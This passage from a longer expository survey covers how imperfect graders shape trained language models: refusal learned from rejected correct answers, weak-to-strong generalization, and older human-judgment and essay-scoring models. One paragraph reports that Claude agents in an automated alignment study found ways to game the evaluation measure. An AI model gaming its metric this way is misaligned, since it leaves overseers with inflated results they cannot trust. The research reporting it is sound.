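Yue and Vance then tested the policies on the capitals of 270 former and 65 present-day states, none of which had appeared in training. Before training, Llama could name 187 of the former capitals and all of the present-day ones. Afterwards it answered "I don't know" for 98 per cent of those 187 and for 1 per cent of the present-day capitals.

To test whether the 12 verdicts were responsible, the researchers built graders that copied a judge's rejections on the training questions, then changed only those 12 verdicts. The lenient grader copied the Qwen3.5-9B judge and accepted about as many answers as the key did. The strict grader copied a judge based on Mistral-Nemo and accepted only about 35 per cent. Each percentage in the next table is the share of the former capitals the model had known that it now refused to give.

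| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama, lenient grader | Llama, strict grader | Qwen, strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | not tested | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | not tested | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 90% | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages only two or three runs, which sometimes differed a lot. With the strict grader and none of the 12 rejected, one Llama run refused 9 per cent of the capitals and the other 54 per cent. But with the lenient grader, every run with all 12 rejected refused at least 79 per cent, and every run with all 12 accepted refused at most 13 per cent.

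The usual measures would not have shown this. Under the lenient grader, the policies answered "I don't know" to 6 to 8 per cent of ordinary new questions, regardless of the 12 verdicts. Their scores against the answer key differed by less than three points.

The policies also exaggerated a judge's strong tendency to reject a category, turning it into a nearly absolute rule. At the strictest pass mark, Llama refused to give between 62 and 95 per cent of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted. If a judge rejected only a minority of the answers in a category, the policy usually kept answering. For example, one judge rejected 44 per cent of Llama's correct answers about former states at the lenient pass mark, but the policies trained with it refused only 7 per cent.

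Yue and Vance next prevented the trained policies from writing "I don't know", so they had to give their best answer. On the questions about former capitals that they had refused to answer, Llama was then right 95 per cent of the time and Qwen 90 per cent. Training had taught the policies to give answers the judge would accept, but they still knew most of the correct ones.

The judges had rejected many correct answers about which country a place is in, as well as about capitals. On new country questions that Llama had reliably answered before training, the policies trained by strict judges refused 83 per cent. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42 per cent, and those trained on the key refused 3 per cent.

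An answer key that rejects correct answers can cause similar trouble. On Natural Questions, the string check rejected 37 to 39 per cent of the answers that a more careful review counted as right. These false rejections occurred on all kinds of question, and the policies trained on the check learned to refuse in general. Llama said "I don't know" to 70 per cent of new questions, and four of the six Qwen runs said it to every question. Those four had also lost knowledge. When forced to answer, they were right 4 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the untrained model.

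### Majority votes, by judges and by the policy

Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because they tended to reject the same correct answers. On PopQA, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also did so in 76 to 88 per cent of cases. Yue and Vance formed a panel of five that accepted an answer if at least three members did, with the pass marks set so that the panel accepted 35 per cent of answers overall. The panel rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers about former states, and the policies it trained refused 85 per cent (Qwen) and 95 per cent (Llama) of the capitals they had known.

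The panel was better overall than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the problem again didn't show up in average accuracy. A more lenient panel would have rejected only two to four of the 12, but Yue and Vance didn't train against it. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar finding, that nine leading judges together provide only about two independent votes.

A policy's own majority answer was a better grader than the small judges. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key. If not, only "I don't know" earned a reward. This method needed neither labels nor a judge, and on average the trained policies scored 0.2 points below those trained on the real answer key. They refused to answer about 10 per cent of the questions on former capitals whose answers they had known.

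It worked less well for Qwen, which was overconfident. The TriviaQA answers that Qwen gave in 20 to 25 of 32 samples were right only 47 per cent of the time, so training on the home-made key rewarded too many mistakes, and the policy finished 3.4 points below the one trained on the real key. Raising the cut-off to 27 samples fixed this, but finding the right cut-off takes some labelled questions. Better-informed graders still produced the best results. Policies trained with Sonnet as the grader scored on average 2.0 points higher than those trained on their own majority answers, and policies trained with a judge that could see the reference answer scored 3.1 points higher.

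Majority answers also work surprisingly well in mathematics. Wilson and colleagues found that, on five models, training on majority answers changed the policy in the same direction as training on correct answers, to within measurement precision. The wrong majority answers had little in common, so their effects cancelled out. But training on correct answers still gave a better final result, and they cite other experiments in which majority rewards helped at first and then led to collapse. They expect the method to fail on widespread misconceptions, because the wrong answers would then push the policy in a shared direction.

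### What this suggests about outdated keys

The mistakes in an outdated key are also concentrated in certain subjects. Such a key may be wrong about most current office-holders and sporting records but right about nearly all novelists and chemical elements. Yue and Vance's results suggest that a policy could learn such a pattern as a rule and apply it to questions outside the key. Yue and Vance did not test this, because their judges doubted correct answers for reasons unrelated to the date.

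Whether a policy gives up on a category of questions would probably depend on how narrow the category is. When Yue and Vance rejected 80 per cent of the correct answers to one type of question, refusals of new questions of that type rose by 39 points, compared with only 10 when they rejected 50 per cent. In the audit by Jiang and colleagues, 37 per cent of the key's answers to time-sensitive questions in TriviaQA were out of date, which may be too few for a policy to give up on time-sensitive questions as a whole. But for a narrower group, such as questions about current heads of government, the share of outdated answers could easily pass 80 per cent.

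An outdated key also rewards a particular wrong answer, which the judges in the capitals experiment mostly did not. If "I don't know" earns nothing, as in most RLVR, the policy has to choose between the current answer and the old one. The results on single answers suggest that it would memorise "China" for the question about population without changing its answers elsewhere. The results on length suggest the opposite, because "give the answer that used to be right" is also a pattern that a policy could apply to new questions. An experiment could settle this by training a policy on a key from several years ago and testing it on other facts that have changed since.

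Yue and Vance recommend a check that developers can make before training. Developers collect the answers that the untrained model gives consistently, submit them to the grader, and count the rejections for each kind of question. An outdated key will produce a cluster of rejections if the model has learned current facts, but the check will miss the problem if the model has learned the same old facts as the key.

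## Capable models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels

A model trained on faulty labels sometimes becomes more accurate than whoever supplied them. The best-known evidence comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In their experiments, a small model stood in for the people and a larger model for the future system.

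### How much of the gap the student closes

Burns and colleagues first trained the small model, the teacher, on correct labels for a task. It then labelled new examples and made many mistakes. They trained the larger model, the student, on these labels alone. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, and treated its accuracy as the ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

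PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 70 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, the PGR is 50 per cent. A student that only imitates its teacher has a PGR of zero.

Training rewards the student for imitating the teacher, so a PGR above zero needs explaining. Burns and colleagues suggested that the larger student model had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text, so the teacher's labels only had to show it which task to do.

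The results were best on 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers, on subjects such as common sense, ethics and sentiment. PGR was typically above 20 per cent even with the weakest teachers, and often above 50 per cent for the largest students. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the label, raised the median PGR from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent for the smallest teacher and largest student.

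In chess, the models had to find the best first move in a puzzle. The PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40 per cent when teacher and student were close in size. For a given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. Training two models of intermediate size between teacher and student, each labelling examples for the next, improved the results.

The third task was reward modelling, using the comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT. The students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20. First training the students to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without the raters' preferences, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues reached 30 to 40 per cent by also stopping the training at the best moment, but finding that moment requires the true labels, which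 the student is not supposed to have.

For reward models, the "true" labels were the raters' choices, so a PGR of 100 per cent would mean only that the student predicted those choices as well as a model trained on them directly. It wouldn't show that the student had learned correct answers. The language and chess results are better evidence about correctness, although they depend on the answer keys.

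Later work has reached a much higher PGR on one chat dataset. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23 per cent, with a 4-billion-parameter student and a half-billion-parameter teacher. A group of Claude agents then reached 97 per cent after five more days. Anthropic reports that the agents found unexpected ways to game the measure, and warns against methods that overfit to it. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results "vanished in production".

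### Which mistakes the student copies

With unlimited data, a student that fits its teacher's labels should copy the teacher completely, just as a grader with unlimited human grades learns the human acceptance rates. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this copying. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. The students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some mistakes.

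On the language tasks, larger students agreed less often with the teacher on questions the teacher had got wrong. This is surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to learn the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data.

They then used the science questions in SciQ to test whether the kind of mistake matters. They trained simple linear classifiers on the internal features that a language model computes for each question. The teacher could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce every mistake the teacher made. It reproduced many, but not all, of them and was hardly more accurate than the teacher. Next they replaced the teacher's labels with correct ones and flipped some at random to keep the error rate the same.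 The student trained on these labels was much more accurate than the labels themselves.

A third version added random flips to the labels of a teacher that the student could imitate. The student was roughly as accurate as the teacher had been before the flips, because it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. Removing random errors is also the usual explanation for why simple statistical models of human judges can outperform the judges.

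Full language models behaved similarly. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate but placed the errors differently, for instance on the longest questions, on random ones, or on those hardest for a well-trained large model. PGR varied widely across these sets. The student quickly learned errors that fell on the longest questions, but when the errors were random it often kept improving throughout training.

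In the most extreme test, each question ended with a sentence giving the teacher's opinion of whether the answer was correct, so the student could copy the teacher just by repeating that opinion. The average PGR fell from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent. With the extra confidence term, it fell from about 80 per cent to 4.6 per cent, although the term still helped on a few tasks.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

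Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions the student's improvement is at least as large as its "misfit", the amount by which it fails to reproduce the teacher's labels. If *d* is the average squared difference between two sets of predictions,

*d*(student, truth) ≤ *d*(teacher, truth) − *d*(student, teacher).

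For example, if the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

The proof is geometric and treats every rule the student could learn as a point in a region that contains the true rule but not the teacher's. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the teacher. If the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from student to teacher and from student to truth.

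The condition on convexity holds if developers train only the last layer of the student, which combines its features linearly. The theorem also requires that the student can express the true rule, though a second version allows it to do so only approximately. If the student can express the teacher's rule too, it copies that rule exactly, the misfit is zero and the theorem guarantees no gain. The student classifiers on SciQ could also express their teacher's rule, and they hardly improved on it. By contrast, the earlier grader that could not recognise outdated questions improved on its labels because it could not express their mistakes.

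Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identify three ways a student can avoid repeating its teacher's mistakes.

- **More restraint.** Teacher and student both fit a linear formula with a penalty on large coefficients. If the teacher's penalty is too small, its formula follows random noise in its own training labels. The student, trained on the teacher's predictions with a suitable penalty of its own, shrinks the coefficients and removes some of that noise. If the teacher's penalty was already at its best value or above, this can't make the student better.
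- **A better-aimed penalty.** A student can penalise the features that matter little for the task more heavily than the useful ones. It can then beat even a teacher with the best uniform penalty.
- **Knowledge from pretraining.** Suppose a task has an easy part of its own and a hard part that it shares with many other tasks. The teacher learns only the easy part. The student learns the easy part from the teacher's labels and already has the hard part from pretraining.

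The last of these is closest to Burns and colleagues' original idea. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) builds a similar theory in which the student already has the relevant features. In the running example, if the student has already read that India has overtaken China, labels on other questions would only need to teach it to mark true answers right.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that a student can outperform its teacher even when both use the same kind of linear formula and the same training rule, with no penalty and no early stopping. The student learns the simplest formula that reproduces the teacher's predictions on a limited number of examples. With too few examples, it misses much of what the teacher learned. With as many examples as the formula has coefficients, it reproduces the teacher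 exactly, including the noise. Between those extremes, it can pick up more of the useful signal than of the noise.

The helpful range depends on the noise and on how the data vary, and it can split in two. When Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more features than the teacher, whichever was scarcer, examples or features, determined how much of the teacher's error reached the student. If features were scarce, adding examples did no harm. They cite language-model experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

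Other theoretical work finds limits to learning from a weak teacher. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its framework, training on the teacher's labels doesn't converge on the truth as data accumulate. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds that depend on how accurate and well calibrated the teacher is, and warns that too much training makes the student overfit to the teacher. Developers who keep collecting labels from the same fallible teacher may therefore make their models less accurate.

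### When the data change

A student may also fail if the teacher learned from a different mix of cases. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied image datasets with a misleading clue. In Waterbirds, for example, the background matches the type of bird in 95 per cent of the original training images, so a model can score well on those images by looking at the background.

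In their theory, the student beats the teacher once it has enough labels, if these minority cases make up the same share of both models' data. If the shares differ, the gain tends to shrink in proportion to the square of the difference. With 40 per cent minority cases in the teacher's data and 10 per cent in the student's, the student can do worse than the teacher however many labels it gets, provided minority and majority cases differ enough.

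The same pattern appeared in four image datasets. When the teacher had learned from the original, unbalanced data, students gained most from data with a similar imbalance and less from more balanced data. Liu and colleagues partly solved this problem by retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with the teacher less heavily. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. A similar mismatch could arise if a teacher trained mainly on settled facts labeled questions about recent events, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

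Reward models have a similar weakness. Le, Cao and colleagues (*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, 2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They used three sets of comparisons about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tested each student on the set it was trained on and on the others of the same type. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 points on its own dataset but by only 0.52 on another. A second had a PGR of 1,537.5 per cent on its own dataset, but its transfer to another was slightly negative. A PGR that large means the ceiling was barely above the teacher, so a small gain was divided by a very small gap.

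Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels pushes a student towards features peculiar to one dataset, so they penalized the student for moving its internal representations away from those of the pretrained model. In one case this raised the gain on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. In another, the student still scored 2.61 points below its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student instead learns how much weight to give each of several teachers.

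### When teacher and student make the same mistakes

A student can't easily correct a mistake that it would have made anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much this matters across 12 teacher-student pairs and 15 language tasks. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

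similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement here is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. A similarity of 0 therefore means the models' errors overlap no more than they would by chance.

The more similar a teacher and student were before training, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy between the two models. After allowing for those, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but was still statistically significant. Goel and colleagues say this doesn't establish that similarity caused the smaller gains, because they had no way to make a model less similar to its teacher without also changing its ability.

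The averages also show where the students' improvement came from. The students began at 75.1 per cent accuracy, the teachers were at 79.2, and training on the teachers' labels brought the students to 82.5. Training on correct labels would have brought them to 86.3, so the PGR was about 46 per cent. On questions where the teacher was wrong but a student trained on correct labels was right, the teacher-trained student was right 71.9 per cent of the time, so it must have drawn on its own knowledge. Where the teacher was right but the student trained on correct labels was wrong, the teacher-trained student was right 42.2 per cent of the time, so it had also learned something new from the teacher.

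Goel and colleagues found that judge models give higher marks to models that make similar mistakes to their own. They had nine judges mark other models' answers without a reference answer. One Qwen judge passed 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51 per cent against the small Qwen model's 41. For all nine judges, similarity to the judge predicted higher marks after allowing for accuracy.

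Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies developed them. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copy fewer mistakes, but they compared large models with much smaller ones, while Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability. A capable student might therefore correct a small model's mistakes easily and still share those of another capable model.

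### Learning which labels to keep

Developers can also discard labels that are probably wrong. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train a classifier to identify questions the student can already answer, and use the student's own answers for those. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to predict whether the teacher's answer is right, based on the teacher's internal activity as it finishes that answer. They train the network on questions with known answers, then use it to score the teacher's labels on new questions. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

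The next table compares students trained on the same number of labels. The teachers were models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters.

| Task and student | Before training | Randomly chosen labels | Most trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 0.0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
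| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 0.0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Trusted labels did about as well as correct ones in the first two rows, better in the third and much worse in the last. The general-knowledge result also shows that PGR can make a method look better than it is. The teacher's accuracy there was 52.6 per cent, so even the untrained student would have had a PGR of 78 per cent. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a stricter measure, with the untrained student as the baseline. On that measure, training on random labels recovered 87 per cent of the possible gain, and training on trusted labels recovered 101 per cent.

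In chess, the answer key explained part of the method's advantage. About 5 per cent of the trusted moves for the Qwen students contradicted the key, but Stockfish, a strong chess program, often rated them higher than the key's moves. Replacing them with the key's moves slightly lowered the largest student's accuracy, from 44.1 to 43.6 per cent. Most of the advantage came from the selection of puzzles. The method tended to select easier puzzles, which helped the smaller students but didn't alone explain the larger students' gains.

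The network works on new question sets of a familiar type but gets worse when the type of task changes, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also needs correct labels to learn from. If those labels come from an outdated answer key, it may learn to trust the teacher's outdated answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work, and their method couldn't be applied directly to people because it reads the teacher's internal activity.

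### Can a small model stand in for a person?

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about human supervision. One is that the students had probably seen good human answers to similar questions during pretraining, whereas nobody will have written down the answers to problems beyond human ability. They tested this with image models that had been pretrained without labels. One such student reached 64.2 per cent accuracy when trained on the labels of a teacher with 56.6 per cent accuracy, and 74.9 per cent when trained on correct labels, so a student can outperform its teacher without having seen answers in pretraining. The objection matters less for ordinary factual questions, because a grader asked about the most populous country may well have seen the current answer in pretraining.

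The other reason, which is more serious here, is that language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may be much better at predicting people's mistakes than a small model's. For example, a model trained on older text can predict which questions a rater with outdated beliefs will get wrong and what the rater will answer. It can also predict raters' known bias toward long, confident answers. Length is an easy pattern to learn, as the test with errors on the longest questions showed.

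If people's mistakes are easier to copy, larger students could copy more of them, not fewer as found here, because larger models are generally better at predicting what people write. The high PGRs on language tasks would probably fall towards those in the test where the student could read the teacher's opinion. The confidence term might not prevent this, since it helped little in that test. Charikar and colleagues' theorem would still hold, but it would not guarantee any gain, because a student that can reproduce its supervisor's labels has no misfit.

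The results on random errors should still hold with human labels. Knowing how people write doesn't help a model predict these errors, so with enough labels it should still be able to average them out. The PGR for reward models was already low with a small model as the teacher, so it gives little reason for optimism whether or not that result carries over to human labels.

Burns and colleagues proposed having third-graders label the data for the strongest models and seeing whether the results resemble those with small models as teachers.

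## Earlier machines trained on human verdicts: clinical judgement and essay scoring

The weak-to-strong experiments used small models in place of people, but psychologists and testing companies have been fitting models to people's verdicts since the 1960s. Their models were much simpler than today's graders, usually a weighted sum of a few measurements.

### Clinicians and their formulas

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether a formula that imitates an expert could be more accurate than the expert. He used data on 861 psychiatric patients whom seven hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Each patient had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that yielded 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used these scores to rate how likely each patient was to be psychotic.

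For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to that psychologist's ratings. He fitted these formulas without using the hospitals' diagnoses, then measured how closely the formulas and the psychologists' ratings each correlated with those diagnoses.

The psychologists' average correlation was 0.28 and their formulas' was 0.31. The formula did better than the psychologist it was modelled on in 25 of the 29 cases, by at most 0.07, and the other four were practically ties. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to half the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 86 per cent of the comparisons. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the patients, they did better in 72 per cent.

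An equation from earlier work on human judgement explains the gain:

psychologist's accuracy = *G* *R*_e *R*_s + *C* √(1 − *R*_e²) √(1 − *R*_s²)

formula's accuracy = *G* *R*_e

Here *R*_s is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the formula fitted to them. *R*_e is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum, and *G* is the correlation between that sum and the psychologist's formula. *C* measures what the psychologist gets right that no weighted sum can express, such as an informative interaction between two scores.

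Replacing the psychologist with the formula raises *R*_s to 1, because a formula always gives the same output for the same inputs, but it also removes the second term. With Goldberg's average values (*G* = 0.68, *R*_e = 0.46, *R*_s = 0.77, *C* = 0.08), the added consistency contributes about 0.07, and losing the psychologist's insight subtracts about 0.05.

*G* stays the same. A psychologist who gives one score too much weight produces a formula that does the same for every patient. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will also use it wrongly. The best weighted sum of the scores reached 0.46, so the formulas closed only about a sixth of the gap between it and the psychologists.

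Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings gave a correlation of 0.35, and a formula fitted to the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the formula could remove little more.

The diagnoses were not a perfect standard. Goldberg marks only three of the seven groups of patients as "uncontaminated", presumably because staff elsewhere may have seen the test scores before making a diagnosis. The average formula beat the average psychologist in two of those three groups. A modern grader can also learn more complicated habits from a judge than these formulas could, so it would keep more of the insight measured by *C*, but it would also copy complicated mistakes that a weighted sum could not.

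### Almost any sensible weights would do

Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* describes a similar 1971 study of admissions to the University of Oregon's graduate psychology programme. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the same students. A formula fitted to the committee's ratings reached 0.25. But a formula that gave equal weight to test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.48.

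The committee's figure covers only 23 of the 111 students, because its rating scale changed from year to year. It also leaves out rejected applicants, which probably lowers the correlation. The outside criterion was another set of human opinions, though Dawes points out that faculty opinion largely determined which jobs the students got.

Dawes and his colleague Corrigan also tried random weights, requiring only that each measurement count in the right direction. The next table gives average correlations with the outcome in five studies.

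| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses, set by a known rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

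Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, so most of the formulas' advantage came from being consistent and from counting evidence in the right direction, for example by treating higher grades as a good sign. Equal weights did better than the judges' weights every time. The judges had weighted the evidence badly, and the formulas fitted to their verdicts reproduced that weighting.

Later reviews confirm that such formulas are usually more accurate than the judges they are modelled on, though often only slightly. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 259 tasks from 78 papers and found an average correlation of 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for their formulas. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, restricted their review to realistic tasks without feedback and found an average gain of 0.07 across 52 tasks.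 The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, too small to distinguish from zero. They report 42 successes in the text, but the rounded figures in their tables show the formula ahead on 35 tasks, level on six and behind on 11.

In one of the 11, pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features for each, and then rated how severe the disease was. Dawes reports that the ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. A formula fitted to the ratings did no better, scoring 0.01 below the pathologists in Kaufmann and Wittmann's tables. But when researchers fitted a formula to the survival times, using the same recorded features, it did predict survival. The features contained information about survival that the pathologists' ratings left out, and a formula trained on those ratings could not recover it.

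### Scoring essays by their measurable features

Ellis Page developed automatic essay scoring in the 1960s. Perelman (2020) explains in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that Page distinguished qualities that interest a reader, such as apt word choice, from things a computer can count in their place, such as the share of an essay's words that are not on a list of common words.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for applicants to graduate schools, uses a program called e-rater. It counts grammatical errors, measures word length and rarity, and estimates organization and development from the number and length of the essay's sections. Like Goldberg's formulas, it combines these features in a weighted sum fitted to human ratings. Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023) write that all such systems learn their weights from essays that people have scored.

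Developers mainly check essay-scoring software by comparing its scores with those of human raters. Perelman (2024) quotes a 2012 press release announcing that such software had matched human graders with "virtually identical levels of accuracy" and was sometimes more reliable. But a machine that copies the raters' biases can agree with them most closely.

Suppose the true quality of essays has a variance of 1, biases shared by all raters add 0.25, and each rater's random errors add another 0.25, all independently. The scores of two human raters would then have a correlation of 1.25/1.5 = 0.83. A machine that measured quality perfectly would have a correlation of 1/√1.5 = 0.82 with a human rater, and a machine that measured quality plus the shared bias would have a correlation of √(1.25/1.5) = 0.91. By this measure, the biased machine would seem better than a second human rater, and the perfect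 machine would seem slightly worse.

### Groups that people and machines score differently

A difference between human and machine scores can reveal a problem, but it doesn't show whose scores are wrong. ETS's own researchers reported in 2012 that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did, on a six-point scale. They suggested that coaching schools there might teach students to memorise long passages. A human rater would notice that such a passage was somewhat off topic, but e-rater would give it credit for good grammar and structure.

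Perelman offers another explanation, that e-rater misses many errors with "a" and "the", which native speakers of Mandarin often make. But the gap did not appear for test-takers from Taiwan, who also speak Mandarin, so coaching seems more likely. If so, the human raters were right, and the students had learned to write what e-rater scores highly.

The same researchers found that e-rater gave African American test-takers lower scores than people did. Perelman attributes this to the program detecting non-standard verb forms much better than it detects errors with articles or prepositions. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) also describes notable gaps for certain demographic groups on the GRE. A weighted sum can closely match human scores on average and still misjudge a group whose writing combines the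 features unusually.

### Nonsense with high marks

In 2014 Perelman and three students built the BABEL Generator, a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense. One essay included the claim that "theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." The team submitted 38 essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE, where e-rater gave 16 the top score of 6 and none less than 4. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the limit.

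ETS replied in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). The researchers generated 106,239 Babel essays and confirmed that e-rater usually gave them a 4 or 5. A newer version gave somewhat lower scores, though still much higher than the essays deserved. The essays' vocabulary was so rare that its measurements did not overlap with those of genuine essays, but a weighted sum adds more marks for rarer words and has no mechanism for flagging such extreme values as suspicious.

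Cahill and colleagues then trained a separate detector, which distinguished nonsense from genuine essays without error on 41,260 test cases. It flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 essays from real examinations, and human raters had given nearly all of those the lowest mark or declared them unscorable. Cahill and colleagues also argue that no student could write such nonsense in an examination, and that in important tests ETS sends an essay to another person when the human and machine scores are far apart.

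Perelman agrees that students can't use the generator, and concludes that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist. He worries that students can memorise rare words and pad their essays. The evidence on this is mixed. When other ETS researchers replaced up to 5 per cent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, between 80 and 90 per cent of the scores didn't change. Perelman objects that 5 per cent is only ten words in a 200-word essay. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that an essay mixing some nonsense with reasonable text may be harder to detect than pure nonsense.

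Everyone could agree that e-rater was wrong about these essays because any reader can see that they are meaningless. ETS could build a detector for them only because it knew which essays were nonsense, and it has no such labels for ordinary essays that raters overvalue for their confident tone.

### Language models as essay scorers

A language model can score an essay from written instructions, without a formula fitted to human marks. The Hechinger Report describes a test in which ETS gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 13,121 essays and the same scoring guide that expert raters had used. GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.8 out of 6, compared with 3.7 for the raters. The gap was about a quarter of a point wider for Asian American students, although neither the raters nor GPT-4o knew the students' race.

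GPT-4o did not simply reproduce the raters' scores, but the comparison can't show which scores were fairer. The raters may have been too generous to Asian American students, GPT-4o may have been too harsh, or both.

Other studies use the same kind of comparison. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, trained an older language model, XLNet, on human scores. After finding that it agreed strongly with the raters, they looked for differences by gender, race and whether students were still learning English. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* compares ChatGPT with expert raters on about 24,000 school essays, and also considers family income.

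These comparisons can find bias that the machine adds, but not bias that it copies from raters. If raters mark down a group unfairly and the machine marks it down equally, their scores will show no difference. Finding a copied bias would require a case where the fair result is known in advance. For example, researchers could give raters and machines two versions of an essay that should get the same score because they differ only in a dialect feature that doesn't count under the scoring guide.

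An outside criterion, such as students' later grades, would also help. In one study that Perelman cites, the classroom version of e-rater predicted students' course grades accurately for every group except African Americans. This suggests the program's scores for that group were inaccurate, though teachers' grades are also human verdicts and may be biased.

Goldberg had a diagnosis for every patient, so he could show that the formulas were slightly more accurate than the psychologists but still well short of the best possible accuracy. Without the diagnoses, the main result would have been the average correlation of 0.77 between the psychologists and their formulas, which is the kind of figure that essay-scoring studies report. How closely a formula matched its psychologist was unrelated to how accurate that psychologist was. Agreement with colleagues was not a reliable guide to accuracy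 either, because the psychologists who differed most from the group produced some of the best formulas and some of the worst.

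## What reward models trained on human preferences have learned

Anyone could see from the weights in Goldberg's formulas which test scores a psychologist relied on. A reward model computes its scores with millions or billions of parameters, so it has no such list of weights to read. Researchers have to work out what it rewards by studying the human choices it learned from and by testing it on pairs of responses whose differences they control.

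### How much accuracy counts in people's choices

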